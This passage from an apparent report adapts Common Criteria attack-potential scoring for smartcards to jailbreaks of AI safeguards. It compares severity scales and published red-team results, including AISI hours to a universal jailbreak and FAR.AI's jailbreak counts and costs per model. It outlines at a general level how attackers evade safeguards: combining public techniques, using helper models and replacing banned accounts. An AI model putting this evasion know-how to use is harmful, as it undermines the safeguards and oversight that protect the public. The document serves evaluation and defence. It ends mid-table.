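The author of a security target can nevertheless start from people. For each attacker the TOE must withstand, the author estimates the five factors and adds up the points. The highest total determines the grade. For the safe lock, the author might consider a burglar with no training who spends a month on it with standard tools and has one evening at the safe:

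4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5

A technician whom the manufacturer has dismissed is a stronger opponent. He is proficient, remembers sensitive design details, and needs a week of work and a short visit:

1 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 12

The higher total is in the Enhanced-Basic band, so the author claims AVA_VAN.3. The lock whose attack scored 18 points would pass. Used this way, the table produces a design target that a laboratory can test, but somebody still has to judge who is likely to want to open the safe.

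That judgement depends on motivation, which has no points in the table. According to CCMB, motivation might indicate how likely an attack is, how valuable the asset is, and how much skill and money an attacker will commit. CCMB treats likelihood as hard to derive from motivation except at the extremes, and asset value as subjective. Motivation therefore matters earlier, when a developer decides whether to seek an evaluation and at what grade. Unlike the IEC 62443 levels, the points total leaves motivation out, so a laboratory can score an attack without knowing who will buy the product.

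### Finding an attack and repeating it

The CEM's table combines the effort of inventing an attack with the effort of carrying it out. Smartcard evaluators separate them, because a bank with ten million cards in circulation has to worry about attacks that follow the first success. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a set of rules that European certification bodies share, card users need to know how much effort it takes to demonstrate an attack and how much it takes to repeat it once someone has published a script online.

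Identification covers the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds. It ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the method. Exploitation means carrying out the attack on another card, and the evaluator assumes that a different person does so with the script to hand. The main values are as follows:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0; a day 1; a week 2; a month 3; longer 5 | under an hour 0; a day 3; a week 4; a month 6; longer 8 |
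| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; multiple experts 7 | layman 0; proficient 2; expert 4; multiple experts 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 6 | public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 3; critical 5 |
| Access, in samples | under 10: 0; under 30: 1; under 100: 2; more 3 | under 10: 0; under 30: 2; under 100: 4; more 6 |
| Equipment | none 0; standard 1; specialised 3; bespoke 5; multiple bespoke 7 | none 0; standard 2; specialised 4; bespoke 6; multiple bespoke 8 |

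Suppose an expert finds that a laser pulse at the right moment makes a card skip its password check. Finding the moment and the spot on the chip takes five weeks (5 points) and requires expert skill (5), restricted documents (2), twenty cards (1) and a laser workstation (3). These add up to 16 points for identification.

Her script records the timing and the position. Someone with moderate skill (2) can use it to repeat the attack in an afternoon (3) on a single card (0), with no further knowledge of the product (0). They still need a laser workstation (4), which counts as specialised because it costs between €10,000 and €200,000. Exploitation scores 9, and the total is 25.

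The smartcard rules use different bands from the CEM. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, shows that a card's rating depends on its lowest-scoring successful attack. A score of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with Basic attack potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. A card below 16 gets no rating. The card in the example therefore resists Moderate attackers. Under the CEM, a total of 25 would mean resistance to High, so points from the two tables are not comparable.

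Now suppose that all cards of this make share one master key and that the expert's attack reveals it. Her script contains the key, and under the Joint Interpretation Library, exploitation then generally scores no points. The total drops to 16 and the card resists only Basic attackers, although the attack was just as hard to find as before. The nine lost points represent the effort needed to attack each further card if every card had its own key.

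Time, access and equipment score more points when an attacker needs them for exploitation (repeating the attack) than for identification (discovering it). A day's work scores 1 point if it is needed to discover the attack and 3 if it is needed for every repetition, so a manufacturer gains more by slowing each repetition than by delaying the first success.

Some attacks are so slow or so wasteful that the evaluator rates them "not practical". This depends on how the card works in use. If a bank blocks a lost card within days and the card holds only its own keys, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile. For attacks that use up many cards, the limit depends on *n*, the number the manufacturer expects to produce. Identification stops being practical at 2,000 cards or at

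*n* / (1 + (log *n*)²)

whichever is smaller. For exploitation, the limit is 500 cards or the same expression with the logarithm cubed. A production run of 20,000 gives 1,025 and 248 cards.

The evaluator then adds the identification and exploitation scores, so the total doesn't show the difference that the smartcard users wanted to see. An attack that scores 16 to find and 9 to repeat gets the same rating as one that scores 9 to find and 16 to repeat, even though the first is far more dangerous once the script is public. The laboratory documents both scores, and a bank planning for a leak should ask for them.

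The rules assume that the first attacker shares everything with later ones. The Joint Interpretation Library calls this the worst case and notes that rival criminal groups may not share their methods.

### Published knowledge lowers the score

Publication can undo a rating overnight. Suppose the expert's method for opening the safe lock appears on the internet together with the installation manual. An attacker of moderate skill can now do the job in a day:

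0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 8

The lock's rating has fallen from 18 points to 8, so it would now fail every grade, although nobody has changed the lock. Ratings also fall under the smartcard rules, but more slowly. Once certification bodies agree that an attack technique is mature, evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise that went into developing it.

I think such a score should reflect what attackers currently know, even though critics can object that it then measures attackers' knowledge as much as it measures the product. Buyers face today's attackers, and a score that still counted the effort of inventing an attack anyone can download would mislead them.

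The certificate, however, carries the date of the evaluation and does not change when an exploit appears. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security partly addresses this by asking for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed between the last search and the final report. That protects buyers until the day of certification, after which they depend on the manufacturer's updates.

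### Ratings depend on judgement

A rating is partly an estimate. The Joint Interpretation Library notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a card, so evaluators extrapolate longer times. They also often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out in full. The CEM assigns three more points for an expert attacker than for a proficient one, which is enough to move an attack into another band.

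Laboratories may also use open samples, versions of a card that let evaluators run their own test software. These make weak spots much easier to find, but an ordinary criminal cannot buy them. The evaluator therefore scores the attack both with and without the samples, adds points to the first score for how hard the samples are to obtain, and usually takes the lower total.

One reply to this objection is to write narrower definitions for each type of product. Under the smartcard rules, an expert can devise or adapt attacks, while a proficient person follows existing procedures. Equipment up to €10,000 normally counts as standard and equipment over €200,000 as bespoke. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers devices such as tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours. It counts a day as 8 working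 hours, a week as 40 and a month as 180. Unattended time counts for a third, so a computer running alone for 120 hours adds 40 hours, or one week.

The laboratory has to justify each value, the developer can challenge it, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. A working group of hardware attack experts helps keep ratings consistent between countries.

These measures should make ratings more consistent between laboratories. They cannot show that the points match the effort real criminals need, because that would require data on real attacks, and successful attackers seldom report how long an attack took.

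### Remote attacks that scale

O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices. He objects that evaluators apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for, because few accepted alternatives exist. Cards often share secret keys, rarely receive updates and mostly face physical attacks. Phones, by contrast, handle payments and other secrets in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor, and each phone has its own key. Extracting a key with a laser therefore breaks only one phone, so the greater danger is a remote attack that works on every phone of the same model.

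The factors poorly reflect how many targets an attacker can hit. The number of samples matters mainly when attacks destroy hardware, which remote attacks don't. Suppose a layman can run an exploit in under an hour from an ordinary computer. Under the smartcard table, exploitation scores 2 points, all for standard equipment, whether the attacker uses the exploit against one phone or ten million.

Attacks that combine several flaws pose a different problem. O'Donoghue describes an exploit against the trusted execution environment in Qualcomm's chips. The attacker, who already controlled a media program on the phone, used four vulnerabilities in turn to take over the protected system. O'Donoghue gives only 6 to 8 points for identifying each vulnerability, but notes that successful remote attacks of this kind are rare and almost always need several flaws.

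Adding the four scores would give 24 to 32 points, but ENISA's rules for security boxes forbid summing the steps because that would count the same expert and tools several times. The smartcard rules also rate the path as a whole. In their table, an expert with standard equipment scores 8 for finding a flaw in under a week and 11 for a chain that takes several months. The three-point difference is a poor measure of how few people could complete the chain.

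O'Donoghue also questions whether the rating should include conditions outside the attacker's control, such as a victim who has to open a file. These conditions affect how likely an attack is more than how much effort it takes. He lists AI agents as a new topic under elapsed time but does not propose how to score them.

GlobalPlatform's group aims to produce a catalogue of attacks, a rating method for software and a procedure for examining large amounts of code in limited time. Its slides from May 2026 sketch levels of resistance for software. At the low level, evaluators have little expertise on the target and use public tools. At the medium level, they have significant expertise and adapt their own tools, still in limited time. At the advanced level, they have high expertise and significant time. These proposals do not yet include a factor for the number of victims.

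The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so that a certification scheme can plan an evaluation of known length. This makes the testing effort comparable between products. The standard also includes its own calculation of attack potential, because a product that withstands a fixed number of days of testing may still be broken by someone who takes longer.

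### Attack potential in the EU certification scheme

The EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, has turned some of this guidance into rules. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) is almost identical to the Joint Interpretation Library's smartcard document, but describes its contents as requirements rather than guidance. The European Commission adopted an earlier version of the ENISA document in January 2024, together with the first version of its counterpart for hardware devices with security boxes.

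The scheme's advisory group of national authorities endorsed new versions of both documents in March 2025. ENISA published them as drafts, and they become binding only once the Commission adds them to the regulation.

Evaluators under the EUCC therefore score a smartcard in two phases, rating the whole attack path once, and the certification body settles disputes. They use different points for a security box. For example, an expert scores 2 for identification instead of 5, and the score for access depends on whether the attacker needs a working device or only an empty shell. An attack on a security box counts as complete only when the attacker reaches something of value, so defeating a protective function on the way is not enough. ENISA has left advice on rating software attacks to later revisions of its document for these devices.

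## Scoring a jailbreak with the Common Criteria factors

A laboratory scoring a jailbreak would first have to define the target of evaluation, because several layers stand between a user and a harmful answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains them to refuse, runs classifiers alongside them, controls access and monitors for misuse afterwards. If the laboratory tested only the model and its classifiers, its testers would never lose an account, and the score would understate the effort a real attacker needs. The target should therefore be the whole service as customers use it.

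The developer then needs a claim that testers can refute, such as that no single method gets correct answers to more than half the questions on a list that the developer and the laboratory agree on beforehand. "The model refuses harmful requests" is too vague, since every model sometimes fails to refuse them. Any method that gets correct answers to more than half the list is a successful attack, and the laboratory scores the easiest one it finds.

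### What each factor becomes

The five factors carry over to an AI model with some adjustment:

| Factor | Equivalent for an AI safeguard | Scores nothing | Scores highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | red-team hours | a few hours of trying | months of work |
| Expertise | evasion skill | pasting in someone else's prompt | devising new methods |
| Knowledge of the TOE | what outsiders know about the model and its classifiers | published policies and papers | details that only a few employees hold |
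| Window of opportunity | accounts, bans and identity checks | free anonymous accounts that nobody bans | many verified accounts, each soon lost |
| Equipment | computing power and helper models | a laptop and a public chatbot | a model built for the attack |

Red-team hours are the time people spend working to break a model's safeguards. Elapsed time seems to mean calendar time, which can differ because people can split the search for a jailbreak. Ten people with separate accounts can put in 80 hours in one working day, which scores 0, while one person needs two weeks for the same 80 hours, which scores 2. A laboratory could avoid this discrepancy by counting hours and converting them afterwards, as ENISA does for security boxes.

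The smartcard definitions fit evasion skill fairly well. A layman copies a prompt, a proficient person follows published instructions and adjusts them, and an expert devises or adapts methods. Skill at the harmful task itself doesn't count, so an experienced chemist may score as a layman. Red teams would also need the Joint Interpretation Library's rule that a laboratory must rate an attack as if outsiders had carried it out, even when the laboratory has its own procedures from earlier evaluations. A red team that has broken five chatbots may need only three days to break the sixth using its unpublished methods, but it would have to score the time an outsider would need.

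Records of banned accounts help little in estimating skill. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The least skilled users averaged about 16 different attack techniques and the most skilled about 20. The gap was small because the model could do technical work for either group. These were techniques for attacking computer systems, not for evading safeguards, but a laboratory could similarly misjudge evasion skill if it relied on the variety of a user's requests.

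Much of what an attacker might want to know about a safeguard is public. Anthropic publishes lists of the cyber uses that the classifiers of its Claude Fable 5 model should block and allow, so security professionals can see what to expect. The classifiers' training data would count as sensitive if only one team had access to them, but they add points only when an attack requires them, and many attacks don't. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its contributors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

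The window of opportunity depends on how many accounts the attacker uses up and how long each one lasts. A ban ends the use of one account, but a universal jailbreak works from any account, so the attacker can carry on with a new one. Bans therefore raise the score only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get. Identity checks make them harder to get, but can be difficult to add to a public service. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*.

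Equipment is the hardest factor to translate. An attacker may use a second AI model as a helper. If anyone can use that helper model, it counts as standard equipment and scores 0, even when it replaces skill worth several points. With its help, a proficient attacker might do in two weeks what would take an expert two weeks without it. The expertise score then drops from 6 to 3, although the safeguard hasn't changed.

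### One jailbreak, scored twice

Suppose an expert uses published information and an ordinary laptop to develop a universal jailbreak against a chatbot in two working weeks. She is logged in for only about six hours in total, across three accounts, so her access counts as easy.

She then posts the method online, and a layman copies it in a few minutes from a single account. The CEM has no separate phase for this, but a laboratory can score the copying as a fresh attack. The smartcard rules do have two phases. Both sets of points give similar results:

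| Factor | Finding it, CEM | Copying it, CEM | Finding it, smartcard rules | Copying it, smartcard rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Under the CEM, a product needs 10 points to resist even a Basic attacker. The safeguard scores 9, so it fails every grade. Under the smartcard rules, the laboratory adds the two phases to get 11, below the minimum of 16 for any rating. The layman's 2 points come entirely from owning a computer. An evaluator might remove even those, reasoning that a universal jailbreak resembles a shared master key.

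The total of 9 is sensitive to the details of the attack. If the expert had needed to test her ideas on the live service throughout the two weeks and had lost thirty accounts to bans, her access would count as moderate and score 4. The total would then be 12, enough for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, so better monitoring would have moved the safeguard up a band without any change to the model.

The safeguard's rating also rises with the time the expert needs. With the other scores unchanged, a jailbreak that takes her a month scores 11, which means the safeguard resists Basic attackers. The score rises to 14 (Enhanced-Basic) at two months, 20 (Moderate) at four months and 26 (High) at more than six months. The layman's score stays the same, because copying the expert's method takes almost no effort until the developer blocks it, however long she needed to find it.

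### Weak safeguards or a scale for other products

The score could mean that the safeguards are weak. The CEM covers software as well as hardware, and two weeks of one person's work is little effort if it yields real help with a weapon. The low score for access is also accurate, because almost anyone can try to jailbreak a public chatbot.

On the other hand, much of the scale is for kinds of protection that a public chatbot can hardly have. The highest scores for the five factors add up to 57 points, with 27 for time and expertise and 30 for secret design information, limited access and costly equipment. The last three obstacles make sense for a chip that attackers have to open in a laboratory, but they matter much less for a service that developers want millions of people to use from home.

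The bands are a more serious problem than the points. An attack that scores 10 is harder than one that scores 9, but the boundary between them has no known relation to the abilities of people who want to make a nerve agent. A chatbot that passes at 10 might still be far too easy for them to misuse. One that fails at 9 may add little danger, because the model may provide no information beyond what is in a chemistry textbook.

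The method also assumes that the product stays the same after the evaluation. For smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library suggests three to five years as a general limit beyond which an attack is too slow to be practical, which is about the time before a bank would replace that generation of cards. AI developers can change a classifier much faster. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, Resilient Cyber reports, and a US government testing centre confirmed this. The model was available again within about three weeks. Once the developer has blocked a method, a layman has no window of opportunity to use it, and the attack gets no score. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret from the developer may be able to use it for much longer.

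Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, and concludes that jailbreaks will never go away. If so, every model would fail a test that only checks whether a jailbreak exists. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker has to search, which might be ten minutes or ten years, so there is good reason to grade effort, even with a scale that needs improvement.

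Evaluators would have to recalibrate it in several ways:

- The steps for time would have to be finer. The CEM gives 0 for anything up to a day, so a safeguard that lasts ten minutes gets the same score as one that lasts all afternoon.
- The rules would have to state how often a jailbreak must work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* rates chemical and biological safeguards by the chance of a break within one attempt. At a chance of 5%, and if attempts are independent, an attacker needs 20 on average, and each failure gives the monitoring system another opportunity to notice.
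- Laboratories would have to report the effort of finding and of copying separately, together with how long a published method keeps working.
- The bands would have to come from evidence about how long attackers of known skill take, which red-team tests are only beginning to provide.

Someone would also have to set the pass marks. CCMB expects evaluators to adapt its values to the technology, so a special table for AI would fit the method. But if developers choose pass marks that their current models already meet, the grades will reflect the state of the industry without measuring how capable an attacker must be to defeat the safeguards.

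### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Attack potential has no factor for what the attacker gains, which was central to a dispute over Fable 5, a restricted version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is highly capable at cyberattacks. Within days of the release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive, the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model in this way, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's own tests then showed that several less capable models, including a small one of its own, could reproduce the results. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was.

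In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to fill this gap. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, as Quartz (2026) reported. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. If only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick it out, the score is lower.
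- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the "recipe" for the jailbreak to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the recipe. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

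The last two axes, discoverability and ease of weaponisation, closely match the smartcard evaluators' identification and exploitation phases, except that each score rises as the effort required falls. Anthropic also separates the attacker's skill at cyberattacks, which affects capability gain, from their skill with language models, which affects ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak can therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation, or the reverse.

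The assessor adds the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

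Braband's objection to multiplying ranks seems to apply to adding them as well. Anthropic has a partial answer, because it intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each point on an axis stands for a threefold increase in danger, two extra points mean a ninefold increase, whether they fall on one axis or two. Adding points is then the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, as with logarithms. This works only if a point on one axis stands for about the same increase in danger as a point on any other, which seems hard to check for, say, discoverability and capability gain without data on attacks.

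The sum is a floor. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the real risk, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no quick fix, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
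- The jailbreak is much worse in combination with other known weaknesses.

This rule makes it harder for a developer to play down a bad result after seeing the total, but it can't prevent a low score earlier, when the assessor rates each axis.

### The same output at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software, to show that a jailbreak's level depends on the date. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model could, would have been severe. Getting a present-day model to find it in the same way adds no capability, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the level drops to CJS-0 even though the model's output is essentially the same.

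Attack potential also changes with public knowledge, but a high attack potential means that an attack is difficult, whereas a high CJS level means that a jailbreak is dangerous. When the expert in the earlier example posts her method, the attack potential falls from 9 to 1. On the CJS scale, discoverability rises to its maximum, and the level may rise with it.

| | Attack potential | CJS |
|---|---|---|
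| What evaluators score | the effort of an attack on a product | the danger of a jailbreak |
| A method that is hard to find | raises the score | lowers the score |
| A public method | lowers the score | raises the score |
| Output that is freely available elsewhere | makes no difference | reduces the level to CJS-0 |
| Main use | passing or failing a product | comparing jailbreaks and discussing their risks |

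The scales differ most on easy jailbreaks with harmless results. If a layman can get a model to recite a tutorial on database attacks, the attack potential is close to zero and the product fails, but the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Under the Common Criteria, the developer could resolve this in the security target by claiming only to withhold help that goes beyond public tools. Evaluators would then ignore the tutorial.

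CJS can't replace a design target because it rates a single jailbreak after someone has found it. Two developers might each have one known CJS-3 jailbreak, even if one took an afternoon to find and the other took several weeks. The discoverability scores would differ, but the totals could still match if the jailbreak that was harder to find also worked more broadly.

A moving baseline also creates an incentive problem. In the Fable 5 case, the tools available to attackers included other AI models. If one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, capability gain falls for jailbreaks of everyone else's models too, and each company can cite the others' models as a reason its own jailbreaks matter less. Anthropic defends the baseline by arguing that defenders need to find flaws in their own software, and that refusing a search many other models would carry out hinders them while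 barely slowing attackers. This is a good argument about which jailbreak to fix first, but a weaker one for governments, which have to worry about what attackers can do with all the available models together.

### Reactions and the Frontier Model Forum's version

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, but sees the proposal as a bid to set rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber is more favourable, calling the four axes "a solid foundation". It also draws lessons from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10 and was Anthropic's model for the proposal.

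For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws. The scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced this approach with a decision procedure that takes more account of circumstances. CJS could go wrong in a similar way, because a jailbroken customer service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers are very different problems even if the technique is identical. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft also holds that people should judge an incident by its consequences and not by the technique alone.

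Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale that belongs to the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer that the work move to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit software security group that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the concern about credibility is reasonable.

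In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. Capability gain and scope make up its severity, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood, and the sum of the four scores gives a rating from low to critical.

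The Forum gives concrete definitions for the ends of its axes. A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable at cyberattacks as the same kind of model without safeguards. Scope is 3 when the technique works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without a redesign. For ease of deployment, a 3 means that a novice can get an automated attack with little effort, and a 0 means that a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout. Ease of discovery is 0 if the attacker needs privileged access, specialised infrastructure or a large computing budget. This axis therefore combines equipment and access, which the Common Criteria score separately.

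Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other factors, so a jailbreak that adds little capability can't get a high rating just by being public and easy to use, as it could under a plain sum. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

There is less guidance on scoring jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed papers on biosafety thresholds, evaluations and mitigations, but no scale for biological jailbreaks. The nearest equivalent is the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from 0DIN, which collects and discloses weaknesses in AI models. The framework scores each technique from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score rises with the number of models and vendors the technique affects, and also depends on how easily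 the technique transfers to other subjects and how closely the output matches the prohibited content. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes added modules, including some for chemical and biological threats, that each use a scale from 0 to 100 to measure how much prohibited content a model produces.

The 0DIN score has no term for the attacker's effort. It also lacks a moving baseline like the one in CJS, so a model that repeated a passage from a library book could score highly if the passage counted as prohibited. A biological version of CJS would need such a baseline, which would be harder to establish than in cybersecurity. An assessor can run a public scanner to see whether it finds Log4Shell. Researchers would need a trial with human volunteers to find out what a novice could achieve in a laboratory with only books and a search engine, and they couldn't let the volunteers make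 the weapon. Anthropic can openly discuss Log4Shell as a worked example because scanners detect it and software companies have fixed it, but a biological example that showed a large gain could itself help an attacker.

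## Measured effort to break AI safeguards

Testers have begun to publish the figures needed to define bands for AI safeguards, measured in hours of expert work, dollars, or the share of attempts that succeed. Each figure applies only to the kind of attacker the testers imitated.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs red teamers, specialists who pose as attackers, to look for universal jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. On the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness and get answers to biological misuse requests. On the newer one, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long by AISI's estimate. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the newer safeguards only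 delayed the expert.

These hours are for a specialist whose job is breaking models. AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack, but gives no estimate. Even a skilled outsider might need longer, since AISI's team had two years of practice and worked with the companies whose models it attacked. AISI also warns that the model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information it gives may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

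Most of the improvement would not show up in the Common Criteria score, since ten minutes and seven hours both score 0 for elapsed time. The expertise score might rise from 3 points (proficient) for applying a known weakness to 6 (expert) for devising a new method. With 1 point for easy access, the totals would be 4 and 7, and both safeguards would fail every grade.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. The time needed to find one rose mainly for biological misuse, where developers had worked hardest. Testers often found jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request much faster, even on the same model, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI also found that capability, measured by a test of scientific knowledge, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks in a public competition. It attributes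 the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into building and testing its defences.

OpenAI reported in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document released with the model) that AISI had found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

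A cyber jailbreak took six hours in 2026, close to the seven hours a biological one took about a year earlier. Cyber safeguards may have caught up, since AISI had found defences outside biology much weaker. But the two figures come from different models and requests, and they are too few to establish a trend.

### Developers' own red teams

OpenAI also had outside experts attack GPT-5.5. In the biological tests, they got harmful answers from the model itself through sustained effort, but a classifier that checks its output identified the most serious jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from both the biological and cyber campaigns.

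This is useful evidence that the repairs worked, but weaker evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against the next attacker, because the developer already knew these jailbreaks when it finished the safeguards. OpenAI also does not state how many hours the testers spent on these campaigns, so nobody can place the result on a scale of effort.

Some developers also run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting a way around the safeguards. A bounty can help estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak. If nobody claims a $20,000 bounty, a jailbreak may cost more than that to find, or the right people may not have tried. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company publishes how many people took part, how skilled they were and how long they worked.

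### FAR.AI's leaderboard

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested the flagship models of four developers in June and July 2026. They began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, nearly all adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand.

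The program tested each attack on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It worked in three stages to save money:

1. It tried the attack on 8 harmful requests in a domain and dropped it there unless at least half of them succeeded.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

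A smaller AI model judged the answers. It counted an answer as a success only if the answer gave real help, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. Its verdicts matched those of Timm and colleagues on 89% of 600 answers. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the totals below are more likely to be too low than too high.

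| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | none found |

The predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none.

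Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models. The red teamer did this mainly by using the few building blocks that help and leaving out those that do nothing. Expert-guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains at once. But they succeeded most on largely the same pairings of model and domain as random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points better but did not find new kinds of weakness.

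The random search roughly represents a layman with a specialist's toolkit. The dollar figures cover only what the developer charges for using the model, not the work of building the toolkit or the cost of replacing accounts that the developer closes. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the figures show relative difficulty, not an absolute price. A novice could not break Grok 4.5 for $58 today, but that figure would become much more realistic for novices if someone published a similar toolkit, just as a published script makes an attack on a smartcard easier to repeat.

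### The price when nothing is found

Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for each domain separately. They assume an attacker who watches their spending and who tests each candidate on 8 requests before paying for a full test of 103. A test of that size can usually distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that only just reaches 75%. The cost is then roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

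If one candidate in ten passes the short test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, instead of 103. The short test reduces the cost of a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5 from about $719 to about $102. The cost estimate also rises when the successful candidates are near copies of one another, since ten versions of one idea give the attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

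| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
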